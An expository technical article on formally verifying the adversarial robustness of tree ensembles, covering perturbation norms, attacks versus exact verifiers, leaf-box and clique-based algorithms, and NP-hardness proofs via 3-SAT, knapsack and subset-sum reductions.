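# Verifying the robustness of large tree ensembles, and how the number of trees affects it

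## Tree ensembles and what it means to verify their robustness

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a short series of numerical tests to the input. The two common forms are random forests and gradient-boosted models. Verifying a model's robustness at a given input means proving that no change to that input below a stated size can alter the prediction. This takes time proportional to the tree's size for a single tree, but the problem is NP-complete for an ensemble of many trees, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

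Robustness matters most where somebody profits from a wrong prediction. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave the example of spammers looking for small, easy edits that will get a message past a filter. Malware and fraud detection raise the same problem, and Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested tree ensembles on data from both fields.

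Tree ensembles remain a standard choice for tabular data (rows and columns, such as customer records), but other methods now often match or beat them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared boosted trees with ordinary neural networks and with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. On the 1,815 datasets within TabPFN's size limits, boosted trees ranked best on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Boosted trees also ran much faster than the neural networks. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, also found that boosted trees perform strongly. Deep learning matched them only with larger time budgets, while pretrained models did better on small datasets. Credit scoring may be moving away from trees sooner. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the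 strongest boosted-tree library in the comparison, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

### From one tree to an ensemble

A toy spam filter with three trees uses two features, the density of links in a message (x₁) and the share of capital letters (x₂), both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A positive score indicates spam.

| Tree | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.70 | −0.6 |
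| A | x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ > 0.70 | +0.4 |
| A | x₁ > 0.50 | +0.8 |
| B | x₂ ≤ 0.35 | −0.5 |
| B | x₂ > 0.35 | +0.3 |
| C | x₁ ≤ 0.30 | −0.4 |
| C | x₁ > 0.30 | +0.2 |

A split compares a feature with a fixed number, called its threshold. An input follows the splits from the root of the tree to a leaf, which holds the output. Tree A has two splits and three leaves. Trees B and C have one split each, and trees of that size are called stumps. All the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, called the leaf box.

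A message at (0.60, 0.50) reaches leaves with scores +0.8, +0.3 and +0.2. A random forest turns each tree's output into a vote for a class and returns the majority, and here all three trees vote for spam. Some implementations average the trees' class probabilities instead. A boosted model adds the scores, here to 1.3, and compares the total with a cut-off, here zero. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule for K trees, in which the model adds the raw scores t₁(x) + … + t_K(x), passes the sum through an increasing function ι (which may, for instance, convert between scores and probabilities), and predicts the positive class if the result is at least τ. Because ι is increasing, an attacker can turn a positive prediction negative only by lowering the raw sum. With more than two classes, each class has its own group of trees and the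 class with the highest total wins.

The two forms are also trained differently. A random forest grows its trees independently on random samples of the data, so their errors partly cancel. Boosting adds trees in stages, and each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Developers usually shrink each new tree's contribution by a factor called the learning rate, which tends to improve accuracy on new data but requires more trees.

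Boosted ensembles typically need many trees to get their best results, according to *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025). Jiang and colleagues used 100 trees by default in their boosted models. To tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6, Kantchelian and colleagues used a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a learning rate of 0.02, and a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. The boosted model had an error rate of 0.25% and the forest 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for linear models. The number of trees needed varies a good deal with the data. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used boosted models with between 4 and 1,000 trees across nine datasets.

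A tree ensemble is a step function, however many trees it has. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts the continuous decision boundaries of neural networks with those of tree ensembles, which cut the input space into finitely many boxes. The toy filter's thresholds divide the unit square into at most nine rectangles, and the prediction is constant inside each, so checking them all settles every question about the filter's robustness. Realistic ensembles have far too many boxes to check one by one.

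### Measuring a change

A norm measures the size of a change. Kantchelian and colleagues used four norms, each favouring a different kind of change. The last two columns of the table give the smallest change that flips the toy prediction at (0.60, 0.50), under majority voting and under score-summing.

| Norm | What it measures | Changes it favours | Smallest change, voting | Smallest change, summing |
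|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any feature | small and spread over all features | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | concentrated and limited in size | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | small, less concentrated | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| L0 | number of features changed | few features, by any amount | 1 feature | 1 feature |

Under score-summing, lowering x₁ from 0.60 to 0.50 is enough to change the prediction, because tree A's output drops from +0.8 to −0.6 and the total falls to −0.1. Under voting, that change removes only one of the three spam votes, so the attacker must flip a second tree. The smallest way to do this in the L-infinity norm is to lower x₂ to 0.35 as well. In the L0 norm, it is to lower only x₁, to 0.30, which flips trees A and C by changing a single feature. For the same three trees, the smallest change that succeeds therefore depends on how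 the model combines their outputs and which norm measures the change.

The perturbation ball around an input x contains every input within distance ε of it:

Ball(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

In the L-infinity norm this ball is itself a box, which makes it convenient to compare with leaf boxes, and most work on verifying trees uses that norm. The size of the smallest change that alters the prediction is the minimal adversarial perturbation,

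r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where f is the model and y the correct label, which the model is assumed to predict at x itself. A small technicality arises when the nearest box with another prediction lies on the open side of a threshold (x₂ > 0.70, say). Then no smallest change exists, only a limit that changes can approach, and Kantchelian and colleagues dealt with this by stepping 0.0001 past the threshold.

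A model's r* in one norm is weak evidence of its r* in another. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted digit model on inputs with up to 28 altered pixels, an L0 attack. The retrained model was much more robust than the original to L0 changes, but less robust to L1, L2 and L-infinity changes.

### From a yes-or-no question to r*

Instead of solving a minimisation problem, verifiers often answer a decision question: does Ball(x, ε) contain an input to which the model gives a label other than y? If the answer is yes for some ε, it is yes for every larger ε, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Binary search can therefore find r*, the value of ε at which the answer changes from no to yes.

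For the toy filter with score-summing, the search starts with the range from 0 to 1. The answer at 0.5 is yes, so r* is at most 0.5. The answer is also yes at 0.25 and 0.125, but no at 0.0625 and 0.094. After five questions, r* is known to lie between 0.094 and 0.125, and its true value is 0.10. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues used ten steps, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum therefore takes only a modest multiple of the time needed to answer the decision question, so a method that is fast for either problem is fast for both.

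The search still gives a guaranteed lower bound on r* when the procedure sometimes returns "unknown". It treats every "unknown" as a possible yes, and the bound is the largest ε for which the procedure proves that the answer is no. The true r* may be well above this bound.

### Attacks and verifiers

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a changed input with a different prediction. If it finds one with a change of size 0.2, then r* is at most 0.2, so a successful attack gives an upper bound on r*. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. A verifier proves that no input in the ball has a different prediction, which gives a lower bound on r*, or the exact value if it solves the minimisation completely.

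Measurements by Chen and colleagues in 2019 show how far apart attack and verification results can be on ordinary boosted models. They compared a general-purpose attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels, with an exact solver and their own faster lower bound. The values are averages over 500 test inputs in the L-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Trees | Attack (upper bound) | Exact r* | Verifier (lower bound) |
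|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 |

On the breast-cancer data, the attack's estimate of the model's robustness was within about 5% of the true value. On the web spam data, the estimate was about 35 times the true value. Attacks designed for trees may do better, but without a verifier we can't tell how far an attack's estimate is above the true value.

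The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Kantchelian and colleagues concluded that tree ensembles were the most brittle of the classifiers they tested on digits. The comparison with the linear models is sound, since a solver computed the minimum on both sides. They had only attacks for the neural network and the kernel-based support vector machine, so those two models may be less robust than the published values suggest. The value for the retrained boosted model is also only an upper bound, even though it came from a solver capable of exact answers. The exact search was still running after a day on a six-core machine, and Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack the solver had found within an hour.

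A verifier is sound if it never calls an input robust when it is not. A complete, or exact, verifier is sound and, given enough time, also settles every case, either by proving that the input is robust or by finding a changed input that shows it is not. A sound but incomplete verifier leaves some robust inputs without a proof. This error is tolerable for a safety claim, but the resulting score can make a model look less robust than it is.

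### Verified robustness and unresolved inputs

Researchers usually report a whole model's verified robustness, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at radius ε. The definition requires correct classification because a model that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction and would otherwise score 100%. Gerlach and colleagues saw signs of a milder version of this problem on fraud data, where some boosted models appeared to gain robustness by predicting the majority class more often.

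Accuracy and robustness can differ widely. On that fraud dataset, an ordinary random forest in the same study had an accuracy of 0.77, but only 0.10 of the test inputs withstood every change of up to 0.00015 in the L-infinity norm. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen this radius so that attacks on an ordinary forest would succeed for about 10% of the correctly classified inputs, but attacks succeeded for 87% with the forest in their final comparison, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular forest. On census data, with a radius chosen in the same way, the fall was from 0.85 to 0.84.

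Exact verifiers can take a very long time on some inputs, so experimenters set a time limit, and an input that reaches it (a timeout) stays unresolved. Suppose a test set holds 200 messages. The model misclassifies 10, and the verifier proves 130 robust, finds successful changes for 20, and runs out of time on the remaining 40. Verified robustness is then 130/200, or 0.65. The model's true robustness could be as high as 170/200, or 0.85, if all 40 unresolved messages are robust.

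In practice the interval can be wider than that. In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues gave existing exact verifiers ten seconds per input on standard boosted models. For a web-spam model with 99% accuracy, at an L-infinity radius of 0.0008, the verifiers could only place robustness between 0.61 and 0.98. At half that radius the uncertainty was less than half as large, because a smaller ball meets fewer leaf boxes, so there is less to check. For L0 perturbations of one to three features, more than 90% of the web-spam inputs reached the time limit, and Calzavara and colleagues gave no estimate. A longer limit or a faster verifier would narrow these intervals without changing the model, so a low verified score may mean that the ensemble is fragile or that it is hard to verify.

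## Why one tree is easy to verify and many together are not

### Measuring the distance to every leaf

The leaf boxes of a single tree cover the whole input space without overlapping. To change the tree's output, an attacker must move the input into a box with a different label. A verifier can therefore measure the distance from the input to every such box and take the smallest. Chen and colleagues showed that this procedure gives r* exactly in the L-infinity norm, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

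The splits determine the boxes. At the root, the box is unlimited in every direction. A split of the form xₜ ≤ η divides a node's box in two along feature t. The left child's interval ends at η and the right child's begins there, unless an earlier split on the same feature already set a tighter limit. The intervals for all other features stay as they were. At a leaf whose interval for feature t runs from l (excluded) to r (included), the smallest change that brings xₜ inside is

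δₜ = 0 if l < xₜ ≤ r; xₜ − r if xₜ > r; l − xₜ if xₜ ≤ l.

The distance from the input to the leaf is the norm of the d changes δ₁, …, δ_d.

Suppose a new spam tree uses the same two features as the toy filter. Its root tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.40. The left child tests whether x₂ ≤ 0.30, and the right child tests whether x₂ ≤ 0.25. The message at (0.60, 0.50) falls into the last of the four boxes, where x₁ > 0.40 and x₂ > 0.25, and the tree labels it as spam.

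| Leaf box | Label | Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | L-infinity distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.40, x₂ ≤ 0.30 | not spam | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.40, x₂ > 0.30 | spam | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x₁ > 0.40, x₂ ≤ 0.25 | not spam | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ > 0.40, x₂ > 0.25 | spam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first and third boxes matter, since the other two have the correct label. In the L-infinity norm, the first box is nearer and r* is 0.20. In the L1 norm, the third is nearer and r* is 0.25, because reaching the first box requires changing both features and the L1 norm adds the two changes.

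The choice of norm affects the answer but hardly changes the amount of computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the same procedure is exact for every ℓₚ norm, including L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. It finds the point of a box nearest to the input by keeping each feature that already lies in its interval and moving every other feature to the closer end. This minimizes the change to every feature at once, so no other point in the box is closer under any of these norms.

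The calculation takes O(nd) time for a tree with n leaves and d features. For a tree with 64 leaves that classifies images of 784 pixels, that is about 50,000 comparisons. The boxes do not depend on the input, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them for a whole test set.

Chen and colleagues also gave a version that takes O(n) time. It walks through the tree from the root and keeps a single box, which it updates at each step. Each step down changes one interval, so the verifier can update the distance without rechecking the other features. In the L-infinity norm, the new distance is the larger of the old distance and the change required by the new interval. On the way back up, the verifier restores the interval and tries the other branch. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extended this faster version to the other norms. For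 L1 and L2, the update subtracts the feature's old contribution to the distance and adds the new one.

### Two trees that no single change can fool

Suppose a verifier runs the single-tree algorithm on every tree of an ensemble that decides by majority vote. If an attacker can flip only a minority of the trees, the vote is safe. If an attacker can flip a majority when attacking each tree separately, the result is inconclusive, because there might be no single changed input that flips a majority at once.

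Calzavara and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with three trees that split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, the correct class is +1, and the attacker may change the value by up to 2, so it can be anywhere from 9 to 13.

| Value after the change | Tree 1 (splits at 10) | Tree 2 (splits at 12) | Tree 3 (splits at 17) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
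| above 10, up to 12 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| above 12, up to 13 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

An attacker can flip tree 1 by lowering the value to 10 or less, and tree 2 by raising it above 12. No value does both, and adding the two changes, −2 and +2, gives back the original input. At least two trees are right whatever the attacker does, so the ensemble is robust at this input. A tree-by-tree check cannot prove this because it shows only that two of the three trees are vulnerable, which would be enough to lose the vote if both could fail together.

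Trees 2 and 3 cannot conflict in this way. Their thresholds are 5 apart, more than twice the permitted change, so no starting value is within reach of both. From 14 the attacker can flip only tree 2, from 16 only tree 3, and from 15 neither. Two trees can conflict over a feature only if they split it at nearby values.

In norms other than L-infinity, two changes can also be incompatible because together they exceed the allowed radius. In the toy filter, an L1 radius of 0.20 lets an attacker flip tree A (by changing x₁ by 0.10) or tree B (by changing x₂ by 0.15), but not both, since the two changes add up to 0.25. Wang and colleagues gave this dependence between features as the reason that methods designed for the L-infinity norm, which limits each feature separately, do not directly apply to other norms.

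### Counting leaf combinations

A verifier has to consider an ensemble's trees jointly. Any input reaches exactly one leaf in each of the K trees, and those leaves together determine the prediction. A valid leaf combination is a choice of one leaf per tree such that a single input inside the perturbation ball reaches all of them. The ensemble is robust at the input if no valid combination produces a wrong total score or a wrong majority. The number of combinations is finite even though the ball contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier could in principle check every combination.

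Checking every combination of leaves is infeasible for most ensembles. With K trees of at most n leaves each, there are up to n^K ways to choose one leaf from each tree. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, that is 64¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

Restricting inputs to the perturbation ball rules out many of these combinations. If a leaf box lies further than ε from the input, no input in the ball reaches that leaf, so the verifier can discard every combination that contains it. But even with only two reachable leaves in each of 100 trees, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰). Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

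A larger ε brings more leaves within reach, and the number of combinations is the product of the number of reachable leaves in each tree. In the three-tree example, an ε below 1 leaves each tree with one reachable leaf, so there is only one combination and the proof is immediate. An ε of 2 gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations. At an ε of 7, the attacker can also cross the threshold at 17, and there are 8. Each tree that gains a second reachable leaf doubles the total. In an ensemble of 100 trees, an ε that gives 10 trees a second reachable leaf produces 1,024 combinations, and an ε that gives 30 trees a second one produces about a billion.

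Not all of these combinations are valid. In the three-tree example, only three of the four can occur, and these are the three rows of the table. The fourth would require the feature to be both at most 10 and above 12. It is also the only one that would lose the vote, so a verifier that doesn't rule it out will fail to prove robustness.

### Boxes that overlap in pairs share a point

A combination of K boxes with sides parallel to the axes can be checked for validity by comparing the boxes two at a time. Chen and colleagues proved that if every two of these boxes overlap, all K have a point in common.

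The proof begins with one feature. Let the intervals be (l₁, r₁], …, (l_K, r_K], and let L be the largest lower end. The interval that starts at L overlaps each of the others, so every upper end rⱼ is greater than L. This includes the smallest upper end, R, so the interval (L, R] is not empty, and it lies inside all K intervals.

With d features, two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap for every feature. If every pair of boxes overlaps, then by the argument for one feature, the K intervals for each feature t share a common interval (Lₜ, Rₜ]. The product of these d common intervals is a box that lies inside all K boxes.

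Other shapes do not have this property. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. The perturbation ball in the L-infinity norm is itself a box, so if the chosen leaves overlap in pairs and each overlaps the ball, some input inside the ball reaches them all. An L1 or L2 ball is not a box, so the shortcut can fail. In the toy filter, the leaf boxes that flip trees A and B overlap, and an L1 ball of radius 0.20 reaches each of them but not the part they share. For these norms, a verifier has to compute the shared box and measure its distance from the input, as it would for a single leaf.

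The ensemble of 100 trees with 64 leaves each has about 20 million pairs of leaves from different trees. A computer can easily test every pair, and the results determine which leaves are compatible. The verifier still has to find a harmful combination among the compatible ones. In graph theory terms, the leaves are nodes, an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap, and the valid combinations are the cliques of K nodes (sets in which an edge joins every pair of nodes).

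### Where the number of trees enters the bound

From this description Chen and colleagues derived an upper limit on the time that exact verification needs in the L-infinity norm:

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, reached the same count by merging the trees. Their construction attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each leaf of the merged tree corresponds to one leaf in each original tree, and its label is the majority of their labels. They worked with yes/no features and majority votes, but the construction also works with numerical thresholds and summed scores. Merging the toy filter's three trees gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leaves. Four have empty boxes, because they would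 require x₁ to be both above 0.50 and at most 0.30, or x₂ to be both above 0.70 and at most 0.35. The single-tree algorithm can verify the merged tree in time linear in its size, but that tree can have up to n^K leaves.

The second term comes from a known result, used by Chen and colleagues, on graphs whose nodes are d-dimensional boxes. With m boxes, such a graph has at most O((2m)^d) cliques that no further node can extend, and here m is at most Kn. A grid shows why the bound has this form. Each box has two ends along each feature's axis, so Kn boxes have at most 2Kn ends per axis, and these cut the axis into at most 2Kn + 1 pieces. Cutting every axis this way divides the space into at most (2Kn + 1)^d cells, and one check per cell is enough, as with the toy filter's nine rectangles.

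For d = 2, K = 100 and n = 64, the two terms are

n^K = 64¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰

(2Kn)^d = 12,800² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸.

An ensemble of 100 trees with 64 leaves each has about 10¹⁸⁰ leaf combinations, but if it uses only two features, an ordinary computer can easily verify it exactly. Each tree has 63 splits, so the ensemble has at most 6,300 thresholds. These divide the input space into the most rectangles when they are split evenly between the two features, which gives at most 3,151², or just under 10 million. Nearly all the leaf combinations are therefore invalid, because no input reaches them.

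The number of trees K is an exponent in the first term and part of the base in the second. Doubling K from 100 to 200 squares the first term, from about 10¹⁸⁰ to about 10³⁶¹, but multiplies the second by 2^d, which is only 4 when there are two features. The number of features d is the exponent in the second term and does not appear in the first.

For models trained on real data, both terms are usually too large to be practical, the first because of the number of trees and the second because of the number of features. The next table gives both terms for four of the boosted models that Chen and colleagues tested, assuming each tree has as many leaves as the model's depth limit allows. HIGGS is a dataset of simulated particle collisions.

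| Model | Trees (K) | Leaves per tree (n), at most | Features (d) | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 64 | 10 | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Diabetes | 20 | 32 | 8 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| HIGGS | 300 | 256 | 28 | 3 × 10⁷²² | 2 × 10¹⁴⁵ |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 16 | 784 | 1 × 10¹²⁰⁴ | 1 × 10³⁵³² |

Only the breast-cancer model is small enough for either term to guarantee a quick answer. Both terms are worst-case limits, though, and actual running times can be far lower. In the 2019 experiments, an exact solver needed an average of 0.06 seconds per input for the diabetes model, 23 seconds for the digit model and 68 minutes for the HIGGS model. The digit model has more than three times as many trees as the HIGGS model but took a small fraction of the time, so the number of trees alone is a poor guide to a particular ensemble's running time.

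A better algorithm is unlikely to take K out of the exponent on the ensemble's size without putting d in an exponent instead. Ordyniak and colleagues studied how to find the smallest number of yes/no features that must change to flip a majority vote, which is r* in the L0 norm. They proved this problem W[1]-hard in the number of trees. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm can solve it in a running time that is some function of K, however large, multiplied by a fixed power of the ensemble's size n, such as 2^K × n³.

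The proof turns the search for a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to one another, into a question about an ensemble. It starts with a graph whose nodes have k colours, with no edge between two nodes of the same colour, and asks whether the graph contains a clique of k nodes. The ensemble has one feature per node, and an input selects a node by setting its feature to 1. For each pair of colours, one tree votes yes only if the selected nodes of those two colours are exactly the two ends of an edge. For k = 10 there are 45 such trees, and the construction adds 44 trees that always vote no. Yes therefore wins only if all 45 trees vote yes, which requires the input to select ten nodes that form a clique. Starting from an input with every feature at 0, an attacker can change the vote by altering ten features exactly when the graph contains such a clique. Finding an input that makes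 any one of the 45 trees vote yes is easy, but finding one that makes them all vote yes is hard. This result is compatible with the bound for few features, because the number of features here grows with the graph.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues found in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. They studied the computation of explanations, including the smallest change that alters a prediction, and concluded that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. The first term of the bound gives about 10²⁸ combinations for ten trees with 640 leaves each, but about 10¹⁸⁰ for 100 trees with 64 leaves each, although both ensembles have the same total number of leaves. Even 10²⁸ is far too many to check one by one, and the two ensembles need not be equally accurate.

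## Which properties of an ensemble make verification hard

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve all of them in polynomial time, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

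For tree ensembles, the NP-complete question is whether the perturbation ball contains an input with a different label. A "yes" can be checked by passing that input through each tree once. The opposite question, whether the original input is robust, is strictly speaking coNP-complete, which means the same thing with "yes" and "no" swapped. An algorithm that answers one question also answers the other, so papers on trees usually call both NP-complete.

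### One small tree per clause

Kantchelian and colleagues proved hardness by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into an attack on an ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause at once. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or c) and (a or b or not c).

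The ensemble has one feature per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and one tree per clause. The first tree tests a and outputs 1 if a is true. Otherwise it tests b in the same way, and then c. The tree has three splits and four leaves, and only the leaf reached when all three conditions fail outputs 0. (A clause with three alternatives needs three leaves that output 1, although the paper's brief description puts that output on a single leaf.) The ensemble adds the trees' outputs and predicts the positive class only if the total equals the number of trees, here 4.

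| Input (a, b, c) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

From (0, 0, 0), changing any single feature makes the first tree output 1 but stops another from doing so. Changing two features makes all the trees output 1. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible inputs, so adding the other four possible clauses would rule out all eight. The resulting eight trees would never all output 1 on the same input, although each outputs 1 on seven of the eight inputs.

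Eight inputs are easy to check, but a formula with 200 variables has about 10⁶⁰. A verifier that was always fast could quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution. The proof sets no limit on distance, which is equivalent to choosing a radius large enough for every feature to move from 0 to 1. Such a radius exists in every norm (1 in L-infinity, the number of features in L1 and L0, and the square root of that number in L2), so the same construction proves hardness for all four.

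Every tree in the construction has four leaves, however long the formula is. Verification can therefore be hard even when every tree has constant size, provided there are enough trees, so limiting tree depth does not by itself make an ensemble easy to verify.

Wang and colleagues cite this result for trees of depth 2 or more. The proof uses depth 3, but a different translation shows that depth 2 is enough. A tree with two splits can represent a clause with two conditions, so the ensemble's total equals the number of satisfied clauses. The ensemble's cut-off can be set to any given number of clauses, and deciding whether some input satisfies at least that many is NP-complete, although deciding whether some input satisfies all of them is easy.

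### Stumps when each feature has its own limit

With a single split per tree, the problem becomes easy in the L-infinity norm. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, gave an exact algorithm. A stump looks at one feature, so the stumps that split feature j add up to a function gⱼ of that feature alone, and the ensemble's score is

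F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

In the L-infinity norm, the attacker can move each feature by up to ε whatever happens to the others. For an input with a positive label, the lowest score within reach is therefore

min F(x + δ) = min g₁(x₁ + δ₁) + … + min g_d(x_d + δ_d),

where each δⱼ ranges from −ε to ε on its own. One search over d features becomes d searches over one feature each.

Suppose four stumps score a message at (0.60, 0.50), and ε is 0.15. Stump 1 outputs −0.2 if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and +0.5 otherwise. Stump 2 outputs +0.3 if x₁ ≤ 0.70 and −0.3 otherwise. Stump 3 outputs −0.2 if x₂ ≤ 0.40 and +0.3 otherwise, and stump 4 outputs +0.2 if x₂ ≤ 0.60 and −0.2 otherwise. The original score is 1.3.

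| Feature | Values within reach | Scores of its two stumps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 to 0.50 | −0.2, +0.3 | +0.1 |
| x₁ | above 0.50, up to 0.70 | +0.5, +0.3 | +0.8 |
| x₁ | above 0.70, up to 0.75 | +0.5, −0.3 | +0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.40 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0 |
| x₂ | above 0.40, up to 0.60 | +0.3, +0.2 | +0.5 |
| x₂ | above 0.60, up to 0.65 | +0.3, −0.2 | +0.1 |

The minimum is 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the score can't fall below 0.1 and the message is robust. Adding up each stump's worst output separately would give a bound of −0.9, which is too low to prove robustness, because stumps 1 and 2 reach their worst outputs at opposite ends of the same feature's range and can't do so together. Grouping the stumps by feature accounts for every such conflict.

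The saving grows quickly with the number of features. If 1,000 stumps split 100 features ten times each, they divide the input space into 11¹⁰⁰ boxes (about 10¹⁰⁴), but the algorithm checks at most 1,100 intervals. Its running time for K stumps is O(K log K), most of it for sorting the thresholds. For 10,000 stumps that is on the order of 130,000 steps, which take well under a second, so a large number of stumps does not make verification hard.

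An ensemble of stumps is a sum of one-feature functions, which makes it easy to verify but unable to express a rule in which the effect of one feature depends on another, such as "many links are suspicious only in a short message". In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, ordinary boosted trees of depth 4 had a lower test error than ordinary stumps on seven of eight two-class tasks. For telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the error was 0.4% with trees and 1.7% with stumps. But a tree that tests x₁ and then x₂ fits into neither g₁ nor g₂, so with such trees the separate searches no longer give the exact answer.

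### Stumps when the features share a budget

Stump ensembles stay easy to verify in the L0 norm, where the attacker may change a few features by any amount. Wang and colleagues compute, for each feature, the largest drop in score that changing it can cause, sort the drops, and add up the largest ones. This works because every changed feature uses the same amount of the budget, so the attacker does best by changing the features with the largest drops. In the four-stump example the largest drops are 0.7 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so an attacker who may change one feature can bring the score down from 1.3 to 0.6. The method takes O(K + d log d) time.

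Under an L1 or L2 limit on the total perturbation, some features need larger changes than others to affect the score, and those larger changes may also do more damage, so the attacker has to find the most damaging combination within the limit. Wang and colleagues showed that this is the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They give each item one stump on its own feature. The distance to the stump's threshold represents the item's weight, and the drop in score beyond the threshold represents its value. For L2, the distance is the square root of the weight, since the squares of the changes add up. Knapsack is NP-complete, so verifying stumps exactly is NP-complete in both norms. The printed proof mishandles ties, where a feature lands exactly on its threshold or the score is exactly zero, but small shifts in the thresholds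 and the starting score repair it.

Calzavara and colleagues gave a similar proof for L1 in their 2024 paper on boosted ensembles, and it treats ties explicitly. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target G. Each number s becomes a stump that tests its own feature and outputs 0 if the feature is at most s and s otherwise. If the list has m numbers, every feature of the original input equals 1/(m + 1). The L1 radius is G, and the model predicts the positive class if the total score is at least G.

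For the numbers {3, 5, 8}, every feature starts at 0.25. Flipping the stump for 3 requires changing its feature by just over 2.75 and adds 3 to the score.

| Stumps flipped | L1 change (just over) | Score | G = 11 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | score too low | score too low |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 | score too low | score too low |
| 5 | 4.75 | 5 | score too low | score too low |
| 8 | 7.75 | 8 | score too low | score too low |
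| 3 and 5 | 7.50 | 8 | score too low | score too low |
| 3 and 8 | 10.50 | 11 | attack succeeds | change too large |
| 5 and 8 | 12.50 | 13 | change too large | change too large |
| 3, 5 and 8 | 15.25 | 16 | change too large | change too large |

With target 11, the attacker can succeed by flipping the stumps for 3 and 8. With target 10, no subset of {3, 5, 8} adds up to the target, so every selection of stumps either scores too little or requires too large a perturbation, and the input is robust.

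The starting value of 1/(m + 1) makes this work for any list. The score of a selection exceeds its cost by at most m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. A successful attack has a score of at least G and a cost of at most G, so its score is less than G + 1 and, because scores are whole numbers, must equal G. Conversely, a subset that adds up to G has a cost slightly below G, which leaves room to cross the thresholds.

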